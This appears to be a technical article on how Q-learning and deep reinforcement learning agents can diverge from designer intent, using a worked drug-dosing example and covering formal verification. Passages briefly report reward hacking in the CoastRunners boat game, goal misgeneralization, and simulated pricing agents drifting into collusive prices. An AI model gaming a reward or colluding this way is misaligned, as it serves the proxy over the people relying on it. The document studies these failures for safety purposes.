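# Verifying that Q-learning and other reinforcement learning agents decide as intended in health, finance and security

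## What a Q-learning agent learns and what its designer means it to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of its simplest methods. The agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, corrects these estimates with experience, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent can choose drug doses, set prices, trade securities or respond to intrusions on a computer network.

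In all of these jobs, the agent maximises a number rather than pursuing the designer's purpose directly. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, report that researchers have used reinforcement learning to design treatment regimes and automate diagnosis, but that its single aim of maximising reward has limited its use where properties other than good performance also matter. Verification, in the broad sense, means finding out whether the agent's learned decisions are the ones the designer intended, though specialists often keep the word for mathematical proof.

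### A patient, two doses and four states

The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, and a reward for each step. For example, a patient's blood pressure may be either low (L) or normal (N), and treatment ends in recovery (R) or death (D). At each step the agent gives a small dose or a large one. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real drug.

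| State | Dose | Chance of L next | Chance of N next | Chance of R next | Chance of D next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | small | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| L | large | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| N | small | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| N | large | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Reaching R pays a reward of 1. Everything else pays 0, death included.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances depend only on the present state and the dose. A patient who has already had three small doses without effect has the same 0.6 chance of reaching N on the fourth as a new patient has on the first. A doctor might well doubt that, but the model can't account for earlier doses unless the designer adds the number of them to the state.

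A policy is the rule that gives the action for each state. Here the agent must choose between two doses in each of two states, so there are four deterministic policies, such as "large in L, small in N". To compare them, the agent needs a way to add up reward over time. It uses a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.8, the path from L to N to R is worth 0.8 at the start, because the reward comes on the second step and is discounted once. If the patient spends an extra step in L, the path is worth 0.64.

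A Q-value is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts well afterwards. In N the comparison is easy. Writing V(L) for the best Q-value available in L:

Q(N, small) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × V(L)

Q(N, large) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × V(L)

The second terms are identical, so the small dose is better in N by exactly 0.2, whatever happens in L. The choice in L is less obvious. Neither dose earns an immediate reward there, so each dose's value comes entirely from the states that follow, and the values of those states depend in turn on the choice in L. Watkins and Dayan (1992) concede in *Q-Learning* that this "might look circular", but the values are well defined, and anyone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate them with dynamic programming, a standard method. Q-learning is for an agent that does not know those probabilities.

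### One step of learning

The simplest version, tabular Q-learning, stores one number for every pair of state and action. The dosing agent therefore stores four. After each step it changes one of them, the entry for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

Here, s is the old state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the new state and γ the discount factor. The maximum runs over all actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

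Suppose that the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor 0.8, that the table holds 0.2 for a large dose in L, and that the best entry for N is 0.5. The agent gives a large dose to a patient in L, and the patient moves to N. No reward arrives. The new entry is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22.

If the patient had died, the bracket would have been zero and the entry would have fallen to 0.18. The first outcome occurs in 80% of cases and death in 20%, so if the best entry for N stayed at 0.5, repeated large doses would move the estimate towards 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and it would then fluctuate around that value. In practice the entry for N also changes, because the agent is learning about N at the same time. Every estimate depends on other estimates, all of them wrong at the start, so it is not obvious that the whole table will ever become accurate.

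### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Watkins had outlined a proof in 1989 that it does, and Watkins and Dayan gave the full version. Their conditions are these:

- The world is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The agent stores its Q-values in a look-up table.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
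- For each pair of state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

If all of this holds then, with probability 1, every entry in the table tends to the true Q-value of the best policy.

The worked step above violates the condition on learning rates. The rates must add up to infinity, so that an estimate can move any distance from a bad starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the random jitter dies out. A constant rate of 0.1 meets the first requirement but not the second, so even after ten thousand patients, a single death still cuts the entry for the large dose in L by a tenth. A rate that shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on over successive tries meets both.

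Watkins and Dayan base their proof on an imagined card game. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state from one past step, and the latest card is on top of the deck. To simulate a dose, a player goes down the deck to the first card with the right state and action, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads is the learning rate at that step. If the coin lands heads, the player replays the card; otherwise, the player keeps searching down the deck. Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's table after n steps holds exactly the optimal values for this game, and that the game comes to resemble the real process as the deck grows. The result therefore depends on an endless supply of new cards from the real process for every pair of state and action. They remark that no method could be sure of finding the best policy with less.

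They also extend the theorem to a discount factor of exactly 1, provided the process is certain to end in an absorbing state. The dosing example meets this condition because every patient eventually reaches R or D.

In the limit, the agent therefore finds the best policy for the stated reward in the stated model, where "best" means only the highest expected discounted reward. The theorem does not specify when the table will be good enough, or show that the reward the designer wrote down is desirable. If a patient's prospects depend on something missing from the state, such as a weak heart, the first condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

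### When the table is too large

A table with four entries is easy to write out, but a patient record with ten measurements, each sorted into ten bands, already has ten billion possible states. Landers and Doryab put the number of states in the board game Go at about 10^170, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. No agent can visit all of those states once, let alone infinitely often, so it has to generalise from the states it has visited to those it has not.

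A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the state as input and returns an estimated Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between its current estimate and the bracketed quantity in the update rule (reward plus discounted best next value). Google DeepMind presented the method in *Nature* in February 2015. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), the company's own account, reports results for one network design with one set of tuning parameters, given only the screen pixels, the available moves and the score. Across 49 Atari games, it beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 and scored above 75% of a professional player's level in more than half. The method also used experience replay, which stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. Performance fell badly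 when the researchers switched it off.

Q-learning loses its guarantee of convergence when a neural network replaces the table. In a table, an update to one entry leaves the others alone. In a network the entries share weights, so a correction for one kind of patient also shifts the estimates for others whom the agent has not seen that day. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) make the same point about the approximations in modern versions, which break the assumptions of the convergence proofs, but they cite work suggesting that large networks do tend to settle near the right values in practice. That tendency is more reassuring for an agent that plays Breakout than for one that sets doses, because the network may still be wrong in some states, and nobody can identify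 those states by inspecting millions of weights.

Many newer agents use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise expected reward, or actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value estimate together. Like Q-learning agents, they maximise a stated reward, so a designer has the same reasons to check them.

### Learning by trial and learning from records

Requiring the agent to try everything can harm patients in a hospital. To learn by trial that a large dose is wrong in N, the agent must give it to patients in N, a fifth of whom die. In a common scheme, the agent takes its currently best action most of the time and a random one otherwise, and the share of random actions does not fall while it is learning. This is harmless in a video game, and a firm can sometimes accept it when setting prices. For drugs, trades of any size and live networks, developers use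 a simulator or records of past decisions instead.

Offline reinforcement learning uses only existing records, without trying any new actions. The records come from a behaviour policy, which in medicine means the habits of the treating doctors. Q-learning can use them because it is what Singh et al. call an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it can update its estimates using actions other than those executed. The maximum in the update rule is the table's value for the best next dose, whatever dose the doctor gave next. Levine and colleagues describe the simplest offline method as ordinary Q-learning with a store of past steps that is filled in advance and never added to. They think that this may be the only feasible approach in health care, where it is hard to ask clinicians to use even a fully trained policy and unthinkable to ask them to use a partly trained one.

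Watkins and Dayan pointed out in 1992 that an agent that receives no new episodes and keeps reusing old ones learns the best actions for the sample it has observed, which may differ from the best actions for the environment. Suppose the records cover ten patients in L who received a large dose, of whom nine improved and one died. If the true death rate is 0.2, a sample of ten will contain exactly one death about 27% of the time. Replaying these records endlessly would then give the exact solution to a problem in which the large dose kills one patient in ten, instead of the true two in ten.

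Missing records are worse than sparse ones. If every entry in the table starts at 1 and the doctors never gave a large dose in L, the entry for the large dose stays at 1, while learning from the records lowers the entry for the small dose to its proper level. The agent then recommends the large dose to every patient in L without any evidence. An agent learning by trial would make the same mistake at first, but the results from its first patients would correct it.

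Levine and colleagues trace the difficulty to "what if" questions. To improve on the doctors, a policy has to do something they did not do, and the data do not directly show how that would turn out. The new policy also leads patients into states that are rare in the records. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Levine and colleagues illustrate its effect with a result on imitation, an easier task in which the data include the correct action for every recorded state. In this result, the learner makes H decisions in a row and errs in a fraction ε of decisions on states like those in the data. If it can also collect correct answers for the states that its own policy leads to, the bound on its expected number of errors grows as Hε. If it has only the original records, the best possible bound grows as H²ε. For an error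 rate of 1% and 20 decisions, Hε is 0.2 and H²ε is 4. The second figure is a worst case, and many real problems are easier, but one early mistake can take the policy to a state where its training no longer helps. In 2020, Levine and colleagues knew of no useful condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy for any offline algorithm.

### Four questions that look like one

Suppose a hospital finds its agent giving large doses to patients in L, and the doctors are sure this is wrong. Their complaint that the agent does not do what they intended could have at least four explanations, which call for different repairs.

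The reward may fail to express the intention. In the example, a death gives a reward of 0, the same as another step of low pressure, and the discount factor favours speed, so with heavy enough discounting the highest-value policy gives the wrong dose in L. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes this gap measurable in a set of small test environments, each of which has both a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance function for what the designers want. Hospitals have no such function, only the judgement of the people who wrote the reward. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, answer the old question of whether a single number can express that judgement with "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

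An incomplete reward can still be adequate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, ranks safety specifications from none at all to one that encodes everything people might want in every context. A dosing reward will not come near the top of that scale, but it may not need to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes, argues that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. For example, leaving the drug's price out of the dosing reward is harmless if price would not change which dose should be given.

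The model or the data may not match the world, even if the reward is perfect. For example, the agent may have learned from ten patients who happened to do well, or from a simulator whose author guessed the death rate. The list of states can also be wrong. Levine and colleagues suggest that medicine often fits a partially observed MDP better, in which the agent sees symptoms and test results but not the patient's true condition. Similarly, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* separates the world model from the safety specification because a guarantee depends on both, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

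The agent may not have learned the best policy. In the dosing example, anyone can check this by working out the exact Q-values with a few lines of algebra. For a deep Q-network, there are no such exact values to compare against, and a poor policy may result from too little training, a badly chosen learning rate or a network that fails to distinguish two kinds of patient.

Deployment may not resemble training. A policy that was right for one hospital's patients can be wrong at another, where patients are older and tolerate the large dose badly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy also helps to create its own inputs, because each action shapes the next state, so small errors can build up over a long run even if every single decision looks sound. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a more troubling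 case, in which a system trained on a correct reward behaves competently in new circumstances but pursues a different goal. The paper separates an ideal objective (what the designers have in mind), a design objective (what they build the system with) and a revealed objective (what best describes the resulting behaviour). A gap between the ideal and design objectives is a fault in the reward, but the revealed objective can differ from the design objective even when the reward has no fault.

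*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes the specification of a reinforcement learning system to include the environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward, so "misspecification" there covers much of what the four questions separate. That broader usage isn't wrong, but it does little to help the hospital choose a remedy. If the records are thin, rewriting the reward will not help, but a reward that favours speed over survival has to be rewritten however many records there are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* draws the same practical conclusion about AI failures in general, that investigators have to trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before they blame the objective.

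The standard terms in safety engineering for part of this are "validate" and "verify". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "validate" for checking that the specified properties are desirable and "verify" for checking that the system meets its specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats the two as separate research tasks. By these definitions, an agent can pass verification in full and still do the wrong thing, because the first of the four questions is about validation.

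### Prove, limit, measure, read

Researchers check learned policies in four main ways. They prove mathematically that a precise statement about the agent's behaviour holds for every input in a given set or every sequence of events in a model. They add a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions as the agent proposes them. They measure how patients, portfolios or networks fare under the policy, using trials, simulations or estimates from past records. Or they put the policy into a form that a clinician, trader or security analyst can read, question and overrule.

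## How a learned policy departs from the designer's intention

Proofs, run-time limits, outcome measures and human review each catch some faults and miss others, depending on how the fault arises. Some faults appear even in a four-entry Q-table that has converged exactly. Others arise only when the agent uses a neural network, learns from a fixed set of records, or acts in an environment that changes after training.

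### A reward that puts speed before survival

Suppose that the dosing agent has met every condition of the convergence theorem, so that its table holds the exact Q-values for a discount factor of 0.8. The small dose is better in N, which gives V(N) = 0.9 + 0.08 × V(L). A large dose in L leads to N with probability 0.8, so

Q(L, large) = 0.8 × 0.8 × V(N) = 0.64 × V(N).

If the large dose is the better one in L, V(L) equals this value, and solving the two equations gives V(N) = 0.949 and Q(L, large) = 0.607. For the small dose,

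Q(L, small) = 0.8 × (0.3 × 0.607 + 0.6 × 0.949) = 0.601.

The agent therefore gives the large dose to every patient in L. Under this policy, about 217 of every 1,000 patients who start in L die, compared with about 156 if the agent gave the small dose throughout. A doctor who wanted the patients to live would not choose the large dose, but the agent learned to choose it because it maximizes the specified reward.

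The small dose leaves 30% of patients in L for another step, and each step of delay reduces the value of recovery by a fifth. A discount factor of 0.8 affects the calculation in the same way as a 20% chance, at every step, that treatment stops with nothing gained. The agent is weighing a real risk of death against this fictitious one. Always giving the small dose in L is worth 0.6γ / (1 − 0.3γ) × V(N), while the large dose is worth 0.8γ × V(N). The preference reverses where these values are equal, which is when 1 − 0.3γ = 0.75, so γ is about 0.833.

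| Discount factor | Q(L, large) | Q(L, small) | Dose chosen in L | Deaths per 1,000 starting in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.331 | large | 217 |
| 0.8 | 0.607 | 0.601 | large | 217 |
| 0.9 | 0.694 | 0.713 | small | 156 |
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.844 | small | 156 |

*Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) gives two interpretations of the discount factor. It can express a real preference for early rewards, or it can keep the values finite in a task that never ends. Neither applies to the dosing agent, because treatment always ends and the doctors care far more about survival than about speed. A designer who copies 0.8 from another project makes a medical judgement without noticing it. Once noticed, the problem is easy to fix, because the designer can either raise the discount factor above 0.833 or keep it at 0.8 and add a penalty of 0.12 for each death. But finding the problem took exact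 knowledge of the transition probabilities, which a real hospital doesn't have.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a well-known case in which OpenAI trained an agent on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. The designers had assumed that a high score meant a good race, which is true when people play the game in the usual way.

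A faulty reward affects agents that store their values in a table as well as those that use a neural network, and more training can make the outcome worse. If the reward wrongly favors a large dose, a half-trained dosing agent might still give the correct small dose by luck, but a fully trained one gives the large dose every time.

### Overestimates from taking the highest estimate

Even with a good reward, the agent has to estimate its Q-values. The update rule uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a state offers four actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest is +1 unless all four are −1, which happens one time in 16. Its expected value is therefore 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875.

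Thrun and Schwartz traced failures of Q-learning to this effect in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). If n actions are equally good and the errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, each update is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. The bias is smaller when one action is clearly best, because the noise then rarely changes which estimate is highest. The bias also spreads between states, because Q-learning updates the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, a practice called bootstrapping. An inflated value in N therefore soon inflates the values in L.

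Thrun and Schwartz calculated how accurate the value estimates must be in a task with a single reward of 1 at the end. With five actions and a path of 60 steps, under worst-case assumptions, they expect Q-learning to fail once the errors exceed about 0.0094. A high discount factor makes failure more likely, because neighbouring states then have nearly equal values and a little noise can put them in the wrong order. In their simulated robot task, learning failed completely at 0.98, the highest discount factor they tried, even with the function approximator that worked best. This complicates the design of dosing agents for long treatments, because raising the discount factor was one of the two repairs for a reward that favoured speed.

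Q-learning can overestimate the value of actions even when it stores those values in a table instead of a neural network. Van Hasselt tested tabular Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and the option to leave the table at no gain or loss. After 100,000 rounds of updating every entry, with a learning rate that shrank as 1/n, the table valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced this to about $9.60. The convergence theorem applies here, so the values would eventually become correct, but an agent that stopped learning after 100,000 rounds would always bet rather than leave.

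Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. To update A, the agent finds the action with the highest value in A for the next state, but uses that action's value from B. In the example with four worthless actions, the agent picks an action with a lucky estimate in A. The estimate for that action in B is independent of that luck and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its expected value is 0 and the bias disappears.

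When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning can underestimate the highest value. In N, the small dose is worth 0.949 and the large dose 0.749. If noise puts the large dose first in table A a quarter of the time, the value taken from B averages 0.75 × 0.949 + 0.25 × 0.749 = 0.899, which is 0.05 too low. Van Hasselt proved that, with unbiased tables, the double estimate is never too high on average and is too low whenever an inferior action has some chance of coming first. Double Q-learning still converges to the right values under much the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. Convergence is less certain with a network. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows, in a simple model, that approximation errors can give the method several approximate resting points, so learning may get stuck at a poor one.

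Overestimation need not change any decision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) points out that if every Q-value were too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions would stay the same. In practice the errors are uneven. In the roulette example, the Q-table overvalued all the bets by about the same amount but kept the true value of 0 for walking away. In two Atari games where a deep Q-network's values rose far above the truth, the agent's scores fell just as the overestimation began. The paper introduces Double DQN, which adapts the remedy to deep networks. It gets the second value estimate from the target network, an older copy of the main network that DQN already uses to keep its training targets stable.

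Ten years later, the bias is smaller but persists. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN overestimated in all of 57 Atari games except Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN evaluates the current network's chosen actions with an older copy of that network, which makes many of the same mistakes, so the estimates are not very independent. Nagarajan, White and Machado instead trained two value functions that shared most of a network, each learning from its own samples and the other's values. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised performance in 47. Two fully separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of underestimating, but performed worse than the version with shared layers. A check that measures only bias would therefore rank these agents in the wrong order. Consistent with this, *ADDQ* (2025) concludes that differences in overestimation between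 neighbouring actions mislead the agent, and that the bias fades only slowly.

Even unbiased errors in the estimated Q-values can change which dose the agent picks. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance of a wrong choice depends on the gap between the best action and the next best. In the dosing example with a discount factor of 0.8, the gap in L is only 0.006. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the agent picks the dose with the lower true Q-value about a third of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap widens to 0.019 and the share falls to about 9%. At 0.8 these mistakes happen to save lives, so a good outcome may not be evidence that the agent learned well.

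### Estimates that run away

The bias shrinks with experience when the agent stores its value estimates in a table, but errors can grow when it uses a neural network. This can happen when an agent combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (any method that generalises from some states to others). Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad", and deep Q-learning uses all three.

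*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) shows how value estimates can diverge, using two states and a single weight, w. The model gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w. The first state leads to the second and there are no rewards, so the correct weight is w = 0. If the data contain only steps from the first state, each update moves w towards the discounted value of the next state, γ × 2w, so the change is proportional to (2γ − 1) × w. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.06, and a hundred updates turn 1 into 339. The first state's value never catches up with its target, because each update moves the second state's value twice as far. If a table stored the two values separately, the second would stay fixed and the first would settle. Data from the agent's own policy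 would also prevent the divergence, because they would include enough steps from the second state to pull w back.

A more powerful model does not necessarily solve the problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that in such an example the model can represent the true values perfectly, yet the updates push it away from them. In Atari games, Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues found that larger networks were less stable, although they had expected them to behave more like tables and so be more stable.

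"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" reports experiments on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings. Rewards were limited to between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed 100. With ordinary Q-learning updates, 61% of the runs produced values beyond that limit. Estimates often passed a million and then returned to a plausible size, but none grew without bound. Such episodes were rarer with target networks and with updates that used several steps of real reward before bootstrapping. These results are much milder than the theory allows, but if training stops during such an episode, the deployed network will have wildly wrong values. Most applications also lack a simple limit like 100 against which to check them.

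With neural networks, learning can diverge even when only two parts of the triad are present, so the claim in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) that any two are safe together is too strong. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes an example in which learning from the agent's own behaviour diverges. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows that off-policy data and the network's nonlinearity are separate sources of instability, and that either can break the condition for convergence.

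Gallici and colleagues also prove that learning converges, even with off-policy data and no target network, if the designer rescales the signals inside the network (a technique called LayerNorm) and keeps its weights small. Their method converged in a classic counterexample where the unmodified versions diverged. The proof covers only convergence, and they say that the learned values may still differ from the true ones.

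Chen and colleagues still call the training of deep Q-networks "notoriously unstable" and describe a feedback loop that earlier work on bias had missed. When an action earns a reward, the network also raises that action's value in similar states, including the next one. The same action then tends to have the highest estimated value in the next state, which raises the original estimate further. If training replays one such step repeatedly, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single reward of 1 could therefore be valued at 100, as if the agent received it at every step forever.

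### Doses that nobody gave

When an agent learns only from patient records, it has no data to correct its estimated value of a dose that doctors never gave. If the estimates are stored in a table, counting the records for each entry shows which ones have no data. A neural network produces an estimate for every dose in every state, and the number alone doesn't show whether any data supports it.

Fujimoto and colleagues named this fault extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). The agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, even when no data support the estimate. Suppose the doctors never gave a large dose in N, and the network estimates its value at 1.2, although no policy can earn more than 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the value of a large dose in L becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.768 instead of 0.607. Even thousands of records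 of large doses in L would not correct this estimate, because it depends on a guess about N.

One remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, restricts the agent to actions that resemble those in the records. A second model learns which actions the behaviour policy, which produced the records, was likely to take in each state, and the agent chooses among those. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested a version for discrete actions on several Atari games, with records from a single behaviour policy. The constrained version outperformed all the existing algorithms tested, which did worse than the behaviour policy itself. Their poor performance is worrying for a hospital because it means that an agent can learn from competent doctors and end up less competent than they are.

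Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent free to consider any action but lower the values of those that the records don't support. For each recorded state s and action a, they add a penalty to the usual training error:

λ × [log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

The sum runs over all available actions b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest Q-value in the state, while the second is the Q-value of the action the doctor took. Training therefore lowers high Q-values and raises the Q-values of recorded actions. If nobody gave a large dose, no data support its high value, so the value keeps falling until a recorded dose has a higher one. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a large enough λ, the method gives a lower bound on the value of the learned policy.

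The penalty can make the agent reject good actions that are rare in the records. Suppose that the doctors gave the large dose to 90% of patients in N and the small dose to 10%, although the small dose is better by 0.2. The penalty lowers the estimate for the small dose and raises the one for the large dose. When the two estimates are equal, each dose accounts for half of the exponential sum. If training minimises the penalty plus half the squared error, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues propose, the estimate for the small dose is then λ × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 4λ below its proper value, and the estimate for the large dose is λ × (1 − 0.5/0.9) = 0.44λ above. These two errors add up to the true gap of 0.2 when λ is 0.045. With any larger λ, the agent recommends the large dose and repeats the doctors' mistake. If the doctors had given each dose equally often, no value of λ would have reversed the order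 of the estimates.

Conservatism, which penalizes the agent for departing from the recorded treatments, protects patients from untested doses but also preserves the doctors' bad habits. The designer can't work out from the records alone how strong the penalty should be, because that depends on how good the doctors were, which the hospital may not know.

### Patients whom the agent cannot tell apart

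Even with plentiful records, an agent can learn a poor policy if its state omits relevant information. Suppose that half the patients in L are sturdy and half are frail. The large dose kills 5% of the sturdy and 35% of the frail, which averages to the model's 20%, while the small dose has the same effect on both. An agent that sees only blood pressure merges the two groups into one state and must give both the same dose. If everyone gets the large dose, 20% die before reaching N. Repeated small doses reduce that to about 14%. Giving each group the right dose would reduce it to just under 10%, but no policy available to the agent can do this.

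Merging also breaks the Markov assumption. Sturdy patients are more likely to survive a large dose, so they make up 59% of the patients who have had one and recovered to N. If those patients relapse into L, another large dose kills 17% of them rather than 20%. The correct entry for "large dose in L" therefore depends on the patient's history, and so on the policy the hospital used when it collected the data.

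Variables missing from the records do the most harm when doctors could see them and used them to choose treatments. For example, doctors might judge frailty at the bedside, give large doses only to sturdy patients, and never record the judgement. If 5% of the patients given the large dose died, an agent trained on these records could recommend that dose to everyone in L, and 20% would die. Ten times as many records would give the same 5% estimate, only more precisely. Conservative Q-learning would give little protection either, because the large dose is common in the data.

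Tables and networks can both merge states that should be kept separate, but this is easier to find in a table, because the designer chooses the bands for each measurement and a doctor can look at them and object. In a network, the merging happens internally. *Learning to Play* warns that function approximation may cause the agent to confuse or misidentify states, and a network can do so even when its input contains the measurement that separates them. The designer's choice of what to include in the state can also matter a great deal outside medicine. In simulated markets, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) found that the prices set by tabular Q-learning agents varied significantly with the information each agent had access to (*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

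### A world that changes after training

Patients, drugs and record-keeping change over time, as does the mix of sturdy and frail people with a given blood-pressure reading. A frozen policy can't respond to these changes, and one that keeps learning may respond very slowly because the convergence theorem requires learning rates to shrink. With a rate of 1/n, each estimate is a plain average of all the outcomes so far. Suppose that a large dose killed 20% of the first 1,000 patients and that the true rate then doubles to 40%. After another 100 patients, the average has risen only to 21.8%. With a constant rate of 0.1, the estimate would on average move 90% of the way to the new rate within 22 patients, but it would never stop fluctuating. The designer therefore has to trade stable estimates against fast adaptation, and the theorem favours stability only because it assumes that the environment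 doesn't change.

A Q-table holds only the starting value for a state that didn't occur in training, so a simple rule can refer the patient to a doctor. A neural network extrapolates from the states it was trained on, which is useful when a new patient resembles earlier ones but dangerous when the resemblance is superficial.

In markets and networks, changes in an agent's environment often come from other agents that are also learning, or from an attacker who deliberately alters the inputs. In one of the market models in Deng and colleagues' study, two firms sell the same product, the cheaper one serves every customer, and demand at price p is 1 − p. If costs are zero and the rival charges 0.50, a price of 0.45 earns 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. An agent may learn this value correctly, but once the rival learns to charge 0.40, the same price earns nothing. The agent's reward function and the customers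 have not changed, but its estimates of transition probabilities and rewards depended on the rival's old policy.

Deng and colleagues tested this kind of change by putting trained tabular agents into a market with agents that used neural networks, which quickly outperformed them. Among tabular agents, those with higher learning rates consistently earned more, which fits the idea that speed of adjustment matters more than convergence when the opponent is changing. Agents that learn together can also arrive at prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. These results come from simulations of two firms, and real markets have more sellers and less predictable customers. Even so, a test against current rivals doesn't show how the policy will perform if those rivals change, and they may be learning from it.

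## The case for proving properties before deployment

A test shows how a policy behaves only in the cases someone tried. Suppose the hospital replaces its dosing table with a neural network, runs the network on the records of 1,000 patients, and sees no forbidden dose. If the network would give a forbidden dose to one patient in 10,000, there is still about a 90% chance that a test of this size would find none. To be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than one patient in a million, the hospital would need about three million tests without a failure, all on patients similar to those it will treat later.

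Advocates of formal verification argue that a proof can rule out rare failures, which testing can't do, because it covers every input in a stated set, including those no tester thought of. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out that even slight changes to an input can make a trained network produce a wrong output. A measured failure rate is also reliable only if inputs arrive by chance, and an attacker who can alter the inputs will search for the one in a million that causes a failure.

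### A network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs

Step-wise verification checks whether a policy chooses a forbidden action on any input in a given set, without modelling what happens afterwards. Marzari and colleagues define each problem by a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy violates the property if f(x) lies in Y for at least one input x in X, and satisfies it otherwise.

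For example, let x be a blood-pressure reading on a scale where 1 is a typical normal reading (N), −1 is a typical low one (L) and 0 is the border between them. A toy network first computes two hidden values,

h = max(0, x) and k = max(0, −x),

and then its two outputs,

Q(small) = 0.65 + 0.3h − 0.05k

Q(large) = 0.45 + 0.3h + 0.16k.

The outputs are 0.95 and 0.75 when x is 1, and 0.60 and 0.61 when x is −1. These match the exact Q-values for N and L at a discount factor of 0.8 to two decimal places, so the network has learned its task well, including the preference for the large dose in L. The forbidden set Y contains every pair of outputs in which Q(large) is at least as high as Q(small).

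One way to check the property is constraint solving, which searches for a counterexample. The solver writes the network, the limits on x and the forbidden outcome as equations and inequalities, and looks for values that satisfy them all. Rectified linear units (ReLUs) make this difficult. Each applies the function max(0, ·), which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so it is linear in each case. Once the solver has assumed a case for every unit, the whole problem is linear and standard methods can solve it.

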